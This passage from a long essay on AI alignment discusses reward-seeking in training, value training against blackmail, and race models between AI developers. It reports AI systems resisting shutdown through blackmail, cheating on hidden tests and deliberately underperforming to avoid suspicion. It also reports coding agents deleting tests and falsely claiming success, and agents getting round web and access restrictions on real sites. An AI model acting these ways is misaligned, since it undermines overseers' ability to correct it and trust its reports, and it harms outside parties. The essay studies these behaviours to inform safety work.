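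The post *Physics of RL* works out a version of this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

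A model's initial behaviour also affects what it learns. A behaviour that the model tries in one attempt in ten has ten times as many chances to earn reward as one it tries in one attempt in a hundred. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, calls this "rich-get-richer". If real training works like this, developers should instil good dispositions before the heavy reinforcement learning begins, because afterwards they may have to displace an established habit.

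Penalising the habit wherever developers see it may not correct it. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets high scores, so training doesn't penalise it. Højmark and colleagues add that when a penalty does catch bad behaviour, it may only teach the model what graders want in that setting and leave the habit in place.

A model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working on a problem, does not always show the habit either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.8. These found internal signs that the model was attending to a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

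These notes are also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved much of its effort to catching bad behaviour that the notes do not reveal.

### Teaching reasons

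The best evidence that developers can improve a model's dispositions comes from Anthropic's work on blackmail. In 2025 the company tested models in fictional dilemmas. In the best known, a model working as an email assistant reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

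In one transcript, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It reasoned that it had to prevent its own decommissioning because it could not serve those interests afterward. Omohundro had made the same argument about a chess robot. The transcript does not prove that the model derived this conclusion from its goal, because its training text contains many stories in which AIs resist being switched off.

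Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think those stories are a large part of the explanation. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, without the tools that let a model send emails or run programs. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

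The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4 and measured how often it did something harmful across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of the model declining to do harm in similar dilemmas | 15% |
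| A similar amount, with the model also explaining its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model hardly improved after training on about ten thousand examples of the right choice in situations very like the test. Examples that gave reasons worked much better. The last row is the most encouraging, because the training carried over to situations in which the model had the power to act. The advice examples were ordinary conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model had no such power.

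The quality of the advice mattered. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the gains survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round used only tasks designed to make the model harmless. Højmark and colleagues found their effect in training for capability, which pushes the model in a different direction. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded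 cheating.

In the experiments, more varied safety training led to faster improvement. This is compatible with the prediction that variety favours reward-seeking. Varied training should strengthen whatever works in every training situation, which could be either genuine care for people or skill at guessing what graders like. If the graders are good, both produce the same behaviour in training.

### Whether good results carry over

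Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 deserve less weight than the later ones, because Anthropic had trained both models on dilemmas much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Training on dilemmas like the test had largely stopped the blackmail, but it also made the remaining problem harder to see.

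Later models may have a different advantage, because their pretraining data may include accounts of Anthropic's blackmail study. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the study, so those models' pretraining data could not have included it.

Anthropic has since described other failures in a follow-up to the blackmail study. AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Their motives included protecting another model and influencing an evaluation. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen a sign of this when their models gave different answers to questions about what Claude thinks and what "you"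 think, as though they had learned about a character without fully becoming it. The difference persisted even in Opus 4.5.

These two assessments from the same company are compatible. The advice experiment shows that training can carry over from conversations to actions, but not that it usually does. Researchers see this carry-over only where they have a test for it.

Anthropic warns in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Evaluations are less sound when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether it thinks it is being tested and whether this affects its behaviour. Cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found such an effect on behaviour in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos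 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared tests with similar situations in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests, contrary to the usual assumption that models behave better when they know they are being tested. The gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what a test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

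This is mildly good news about current models, since the tests may exaggerate their faults. But it also means that a model's score depends partly on how well it predicts what the examiner is looking for. A more capable model will probably predict this better, so its score could improve without any change in how it behaves in actual use.

### What agents do when a task is difficult

Agents sometimes cheat and may try to hide it. Højmark and colleagues describe METR's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that got unauthorised access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would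 look suspicious if anyone checks".

Records of real work give a better idea of how agents treat ordinary users. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding-agent sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent could not convert a test to a new format, so it deleted the test and then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At these rates, a company running a thousand sessions a day could expect about twenty serious cases of each kind.

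Some of Claude's errors reached people outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to escape the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

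Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and these actions much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. But it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In most of these cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A model doesn't need a hidden goal to do this. If it has been rewarded for finishing tasks, it could treat a restriction as one more obstacle, even if it knows what the restriction is for. Hay's stamp-collecting device had the same fault in an extreme form. Unlike the device, Claude often respects people's wishes, but the incidents show that it does not do so reliably.

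### Using AI to close the gap

AI might speed up this research, as it has sped up other research. It should help most with failures that people have already identified and can measure, because an agent can try a method, check the score and try again. Developers can expect a lot of this help, and it could be valuable because many failures in real use are easy to measure once somebody has described them. The danger is that a method can improve the score without fixing the wider problem, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail test, and agents that try thousands of methods will also find more methods like that.

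AI can also be a poor judge of good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues let the model that scores Claude's answers in training choose which examples of harmless behaviour to train on. This worked even less well than the method that left harmful actions at 15%. They think the scoring model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of what was appropriate in those dilemmas.

AI has already beaten human experts at choosing experiments when each experiment's progress could be measured with a number. Capability research has many such measures. Safety research has them for known failures, but not for whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has thought to test. If AI speeds up only the measurable work, capabilities will gain more than safety, and researchers will have less time to solve the second half of the problem.

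Current evidence suggests that developers have made partial progress toward safe goal systems. They can make specific bad behaviours rare, and the improvement sometimes carries over to new situations. They cannot yet confirm that a model has the goals they intended, and Anthropic calls fully aligning highly intelligent models an unsolved problem.

### From today's models to self-modifying ones

We can learn more about future systems from bad results in these experiments than from good ones. If a training method makes o3 favour its grader over its developers, we know the method can fail in this way, and anyone using it on a stronger model needs a reason to expect a different result. A success with Sonnet 4 shows that a method works on a model that could do little damage and whose written reasoning researchers could mostly follow. A much stronger model would have more ways to cause harm, would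 recognise more often that it was being tested, and could do more of its reasoning where researchers can't see it. It might also hide harmful goals, as Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010.

None of the models in these experiments redesigned itself, but models already help to shape their successors. Claude wrote the dilemmas in Kutasov and colleagues' advice data, drafted the answers and rewrote them. The researchers used Sonnet 4 because Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, was more prone to the behaviour they were trying to remove. They could make that choice because they knew which model was worse, but a fault that no test had revealed could have passed into the training data unnoticed.

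*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through a line of models. The first model learned the trait from text about owls, and each later model trained on numbers produced by the one before, so the trait could pass on without any visible mention of owls. The share of answers that showed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation after the owl text to 21% in the tenth. The original model, without this training, never showed it in 300 answers. A measurement of the trait in the models' internal activity declined more slowly than the share of answers and was still positive on every prompt in the tenth generation.

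An interest in owls is very different from a goal, and none of those models was trying to preserve it. A system that understood its own design might protect its goals much better, as the Gandhi argument implies. But it might do worse if each generation went through heavy reinforcement learning that rewarded something else.

Researchers could test part of this now by giving a model the best available training in values, putting it through a long capability run like o3's, and using Højmark and colleagues' method at intervals to see whom it obeys. They could then let the model produce the training data for a successor and repeat the measurements. The results would not settle what a much stronger system would do, but a failure after two or three generations would be a good reason not to let the process continue without people checking it.

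## Why restraining your own system may not be enough

A developer who cannot confirm a system's goals can still limit what it does, for instance by giving it a narrow job, using it only for advice, or having a person approve each step. After Claude worked around restrictions on other people's websites, for example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It could prevent more of this behavior without first finding out why it had happened.

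A restrained system can still be very useful. One that proposes drug molecules for chemists to test does not need a laboratory, and the chemists will find out which proposals were bad. Developers can give the system more freedom on a task once it has done it well for a while, and withdraw that freedom if it starts doing badly. Even Yudkowsky wanted some restraint as a backup. The 2004 plan specified that if a young Friendly AI found humanity's wishes too chaotic to work out, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

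### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. He argued that it was encouraging people to build the wrong kind of machine. He asked readers to imagine that it had designed a goal system it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

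Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI". Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a program like this, because it only displays the result. He thought programmers could set up practically all existing software this way.

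Hay's stamp-collecting device shows the appeal of the idea. Its first steps calculate which packets would bring in the most stamps, and only the last step sends those packets. A tool version would print the plan instead, so a collector who saw that it involved taking over other people's computers could reject the plan.

Karnofsky did not accept that self-improvement would turn a tool into an agent. He suggested that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. He also thought a strong tool could help researchers design safe goal systems, and might help so much that it made all earlier work on the problem obsolete.

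### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later that year. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but denied that this was obvious or that it would remove the need for specialists in safe goals.

His main objection was that people might be unable to check what the tool displayed. The full explanation of why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. A stronger tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. The collector would have the same trouble checking a year's worth of packets.

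The designers could have the tool look for explanations that people understand, but then it would be choosing what to tell people based on how it would affect them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports, with great confidence, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which meets the request because it gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment.

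Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice rather than acting on its own. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the drawbacks of asking a person each time would outweigh the benefit of the person's judgement.

Developments since 2012 support parts of both arguments. The first widely used language models were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Developers then connected similar models to web browsers and email. Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting are separate steps, but this separation also meant that anyone who had built a system without the ability to act could easily add it.

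The behavior of trained models also weakens his argument that a tool has no reason to mislead anyone. The later version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment tended to do what it predicted its grader would reward, and a model with that tendency could give bad advice even if it never acted on the world itself. But a person would have a chance to notice the bad advice before acting on it, so tool AI would be safer than an agent with the same faults, though less safe than Google Maps.

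### What restraint costs

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to do a job and a person takes another ten to check it. A company that checks every job works at half the speed of a rival that checks none. If a better agent does the job in one minute, the careful company needs eleven minutes for what its rival does in one. As the systems improve, restraint matters more, but it also puts a company further behind rivals that don't practice it.

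Companies currently have reasons besides safety to check their AI models' work. In November, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. An employer who skipped the checks would get worse work. Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, safety may be the only reason left to check, and a company under pressure from competitors could find it easy to stop.

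A company that drops the checks keeps the extra income, but others share the danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, points out that the catastrophic risks of advanced AI fall on everyone, regardless of who develops it first. Each developer therefore has too little reason to be careful. Formal models of races describe this problem more exactly.

Karnofsky had considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe goals, since applying them would slow the project down too. He concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. This is a good reply to anyone who expects research on goals to solve the problem of reckless developers. But he concedes by it that restraining one's own system is not enough, because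 someone must also stop other developers from launching unsafe ones.

Epoch AI faced a small version of this problem in October. On three occasions, agents in an alignment evaluation involving another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. They did not access any private data. Epoch AI could not have prevented these incidents by restraining its own agents, however carefully it did so.

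### Ten developers

Suppose that ten developers each have a system that would be dangerous if it got loose, and that each has, for illustration, a 95% chance of keeping its system safely restrained. If their successes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. One developer can do little about this alone, since making its own restraint perfect would raise the chance only to 63%. For a 95% chance that nobody fails, all ten would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

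The risk also grows over time. If each developer has a 95% chance of getting through one year, the chance that all ten get through five years is about 8%.

Some developers work on self-improving AI because they expect others to build it anyway. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune expects the benefits to outweigh the risks and thinks humanity will inevitably build such AI. Clune therefore co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on it carefully. In the calculation, adding an eleventh developer with the same 95% reliability lowers the chance that nobody fails to 57%, and even a perfectly reliable one leaves it at 60%. A careful newcomer helps only by changing what the others do, such as by displacing a less careful developer or giving everyone better safeguards. Clune hopes to develop better safeguards, including methods that automatically search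 models for surprising abilities and faults. If these raised the reliability of all eleven developers from 95% to 97%, the chance that nobody fails would be about 72%.

Developers use similar training methods and read the same research, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. The table compares three cases in which each developer is still about 95% reliable. In the middle row, all ten developers rely on a shared safeguard that has a 97% chance of working. If it works, each developer has an independent 98% chance of success.

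| How the failures are related | Nobody fails | Six or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | about 3 in a million |
| Partly shared safeguard | 79% | 3% |
| All succeed or fail together | 95% | 5% |

When developers all use the same safeguard, it is more likely that none of them fails, but also far more likely that most fail at once. Sharing is better if a single escaped system would be catastrophic, but developers would be safer with different safeguards if those still in control could deal with a few escaped systems.

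Developers can also learn from each other's failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how a developer could justify calling its AI safe, rejects the same formula for many AI systems under one developer. If the developer catches one system attempting something dangerous, it will watch similar systems more closely, so later attempts are less likely to succeed. Among competing companies, this works only if the first serious attempt fails and the company that catches it tells the others.

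Competition has the opposite effect. If one company loosens its restraint and gains customers, the others have a reason to follow, and the 0.95 falls for all of them.

### How quickly others catch up

All this assumes that other people can build similar systems. The most direct evidence is the gap between the best closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people who download a model can also remove its guardrails.

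In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models were three months behind on its general capability index. The gap has grown slightly, averaging four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives wider gaps of about seven months on a visual reasoning test and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open model for cyber capabilities is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months.

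Benchmarks might overstate the open models' abilities, but people also use these models for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that caused a stir in January 2025. By contrast, they say GLM 5.3 and another open model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money.

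A developer that restrains a new ability therefore has roughly four to seven months before people can download a model with a similar ability and no restraint. It may have longer if it does not release its model, because these estimates compare open models with the leading companies' public models, and those companies keep stronger ones private. But espionage or independent discovery can also end a secret lead, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes.

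The cost of using a given AI ability also falls quickly. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years. The earlier estimates it cites range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

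If so, the number of people who have to be careful soon rises well above ten. If a thousand people each ran a dangerous system and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that none of them failed would be only 37%.

Running an existing model is getting cheaper, but training the next one is getting more expensive, and few organisations can afford it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Huawei is one of China's largest technology companies, but its data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

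A handful of rich companies can therefore match a new ability fairly soon by training their own models, while everyone else has to wait until somebody releases one. If experiments need as much computing as Whitfill and Wu's second result suggests, someone with a downloaded model and a few graphics cards could misuse it but could not start runaway self-improvement. The most serious form of the danger would then come from a small number of companies. Katja Grace, writing for the AI Impacts blog, thinks having so few companies involved makes coordination easier than people assume. She asks what would stop Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from agreeing on a pause, since all four have described AI as a huge risk.

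### Strategies that need everyone, most people or one group

In his 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- **Unanimous strategies** need everyone, and a single person or small group can ruin them. Yudkowsky considered them unworkable, though he noted that people keep proposing them.
- **Majoritarian strategies** need most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. They sometimes work, but usually take decades and a good deal of luck.
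- **Local strategies** need one group with enough determination, talent and money for a particular task. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing world politics.

The kind of strategy needed depends on how much harm one unsafe system can do. Yudkowsky thought a majoritarian strategy could work for AI if the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a minority of unsafe ones. Legislation might then be enough even if it did not prevent every mistake. In the ten-developer example, the world would be safe as long as most of the ten succeeded, which would be almost certain if their failures were independent.

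If one failure is fatal and no AI can prevent it, all ten developers have to succeed, and so does every developer after them. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up eventually. He made the same objection to AIs designed with a fixed limit on their ability. If they are too weak to defeat unlimited AIs or prevent people from building them, they "cancel out of the equation" and the next unlimited AI could still be the fatal one. Karnofsky's tools have the same weakness unless they help people stop the reckless programmer.

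Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he preferred a local strategy in which the first AI to pass some critical level is Friendly and prevents later ones from doing harm. He expected the work to be useful even if he was wrong about the jumps, because preparing for sudden progress would also help with gradual progress.

Yudkowsky also claimed that people have no more control over whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe than over the speed of light. That seems too strong, because the harm an escaped system can do depends partly on how much computing power it can get and how well other people have secured their own systems, and people can change both. The agents that have misbehaved on real websites so far did little damage, so a majoritarian strategy could still work for systems like them. But if he was right that such strategies take decades, systems may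 become much more dangerous before this one works.

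## Models of a race, and agreements to slow it

A developer that expects its rivals to skimp on safety has a reason to skimp as well, even if no developer wants a disaster. Simple models of this pressure suggest what an agreement between developers or governments would have to change.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams racing to build the first AI, on the assumption that it will be very powerful. The model has five quantities:

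- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI.
- µ is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and µ, so skill matters most when µ is high and risk-taking matters most when it is low.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

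Each team's score is c − s, where s is its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, neither knows how capable either team is, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth roughly 0.8, the chance that its AI will work, so the team gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains more than it loses by cutting safety.

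The other team can make the same calculation, and both keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of 0.5, where both are 0.005. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would be better off with total safety, since each would still win half the time and its AI would always work.

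In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose s = µ ÷ (e × n), or total safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
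|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five.

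Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader can set its safety level as high as 0.4 and stay ahead. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of success. The runner-up values a rival's success at half its own, so this is worth no more to it than leaving the leader a 40% chance of success. A leader only 0.02 ahead can set its safety level no higher than 0.04.

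In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more, since outsiders test each new AI system and publish its scores. If the race model is right, this extra knowledge makes the race more dangerous, especially when the leaders are only a few months apart.

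Some precautions help a company win the race, because companies that sell AI lose customers when it is unreliable. The model leaves this out by treating all safety work as slowing a team down, so it fits best for precautions that no customer would pay for.

### When fear of a shared disaster stops the race

Armstrong's teams choose how careful to be, but they never consider not building AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gave them that choice in a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed, which costs each player 10. These are the average payoffs to one player:

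| What the players do | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| You alone build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no danger, building is better whatever the other player does, as in an ordinary arms race. If destruction is certain, building is always worse, and Grace saw no reason to race when winning would kill both players. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player should copy the other, so they can end up both building or both waiting. They are much better off if both wait.

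With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, and destruction should probably count as far worse than losing to a rival. If its payoff is −100 instead of −10, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8%. The upper limit stays at 90% because, once the other player is certain to build, the danger exists whatever you do, and your decision affects only who wins if everyone survives.

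*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. In that model, a disaster that would hit everyone equally cancels out of each side's decision about whether to wait, so the prospect of a worse disaster does not slow the race. This result depends on the danger being the same whoever goes first. If a second project adds danger of its own, or a careful project is less dangerous than a careless one, the disaster no longer cancels out completely.

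The players in Grace's game may also disagree about the danger. With the original payoffs, a player who puts the chance of destruction at 10% will build. A player who puts it at 60% would prefer that both wait, but should build too once the optimist does. A single optimist can therefore start a race that the pessimist joins, even if the pessimist is right about the danger.

The incentive to race also depends on how much the winner gains. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A moratorium counts as total safety, and racing reduces a country's safety level to 0.85. Suppose this means an 85% chance of avoiding disaster and the two countries are evenly matched. If both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that raced and was certain to win could expect 0.85. Pausing together is therefore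 better for both whenever W is below 0.3, even if neither is altruistic or trusts the other's motives. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), each can expect only 0.5 from pausing, so the temptation to race is strong.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which two firms choose their speed at every moment. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above a safe level, which rises as safety research progresses. Equally advanced firms both pause if they are only a little above the safe level, but race if they are far above it. A pause is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make pausing more likely. But the firms may still end up racing even if the safe level rises almost as fast as their capabilities can.

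### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs over the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. In the model, racing labs devote half and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share for all three, chosen in their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

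That rule would be very strict. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so halving the share spent on research only delays the end of the period from 18 months to about 22. Gan's formula implies that delaying it to 69 months would require cutting the share from 50% to about 0.06%, which is almost a pause.

Labs race in this model because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. The prize matters more in the main version, where removing it first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, and it is lower still if Gan removes the other cause first.

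Devoting more computing to safety helps much less than slowing down. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing to safety, up from 5%, racing would still carry a 54% chance of catastrophe. A single lab that slows down on its own also achieves little, because its rivals slow down only partially.

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings at once, since nobody could then get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information increases the danger, because the teams in their model learn who is ahead without getting the findings that would let them catch up. Gan also cites a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

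Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, and chose the strength of the prize so that labs would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore cannot show that real labs race for this reason or at this speed. The comparison between policies is more useful, though it also depends on the assumption that extra months make AI much safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, pointing out that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability and moves people and AI labour away from safety. Racing also undermines tests of how dangerous a model is, because their results soon go out of date.

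### Technologies that were not races

All these models assume that arriving first is worth a lot. Scott Alexander questioned that in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten replying to people who oppose delaying AI because China might win. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and all developed countries now have electricity. Cars and computers also made fortunes for their pioneers without much changing the balance of power.

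Alexander expected AI to be more like stealth bombers than nuclear weapons. A country either had nuclear weapons or did not, but when the United States built stealth bombers, other countries had planes that were slightly less stealthy. He thought a country two years behind in AI would likewise have slightly worse AI. The exception is a takeoff so fast that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. But nobody could test and correct an AI that was rewriting itself that quickly, so in this case alignment matters far more than who builds it first. Alexander complained that people treat AI as both too ordinary to need alignment and too important to delay.

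This is a good reply to anyone who holds both views, but there are possibilities between the two. AI progress could speed up over a year or two, slowly enough for a developer to test each version and fast enough for a lead of a few months to keep growing. In that case, a government could reasonably worry about both alignment and falling behind. The recent measurements at Anthropic are closer to this than to an overnight takeoff or to ordinary technological progress.

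Alexander also thought that who won would matter less than people expect, because a safe superintelligence would produce more than enough for everyone. Grace described a friend's objection to a similar argument, which was that the winner might lock in a poorly thought-out version of its values before becoming any wiser. Abundance would not help people much if the winner chose not to share it.

Grace argues for slowing AI partly by pointing out how often people already hold technology back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kept killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Minor obstacles can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into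 a drug until 1939.

She answered several common objections:

- China would race ahead if America slowed down. Grace replied that if America would slow down but for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so.
- Campaigning for delay would betray AI researchers who are friendly to safety work. She pointed out that those researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that many people outside the AI safety community could do the campaigning.
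- Ordinary people and governments would never understand the danger. In her experience strangers often did, and the median machine-learning researcher in a survey already gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction.
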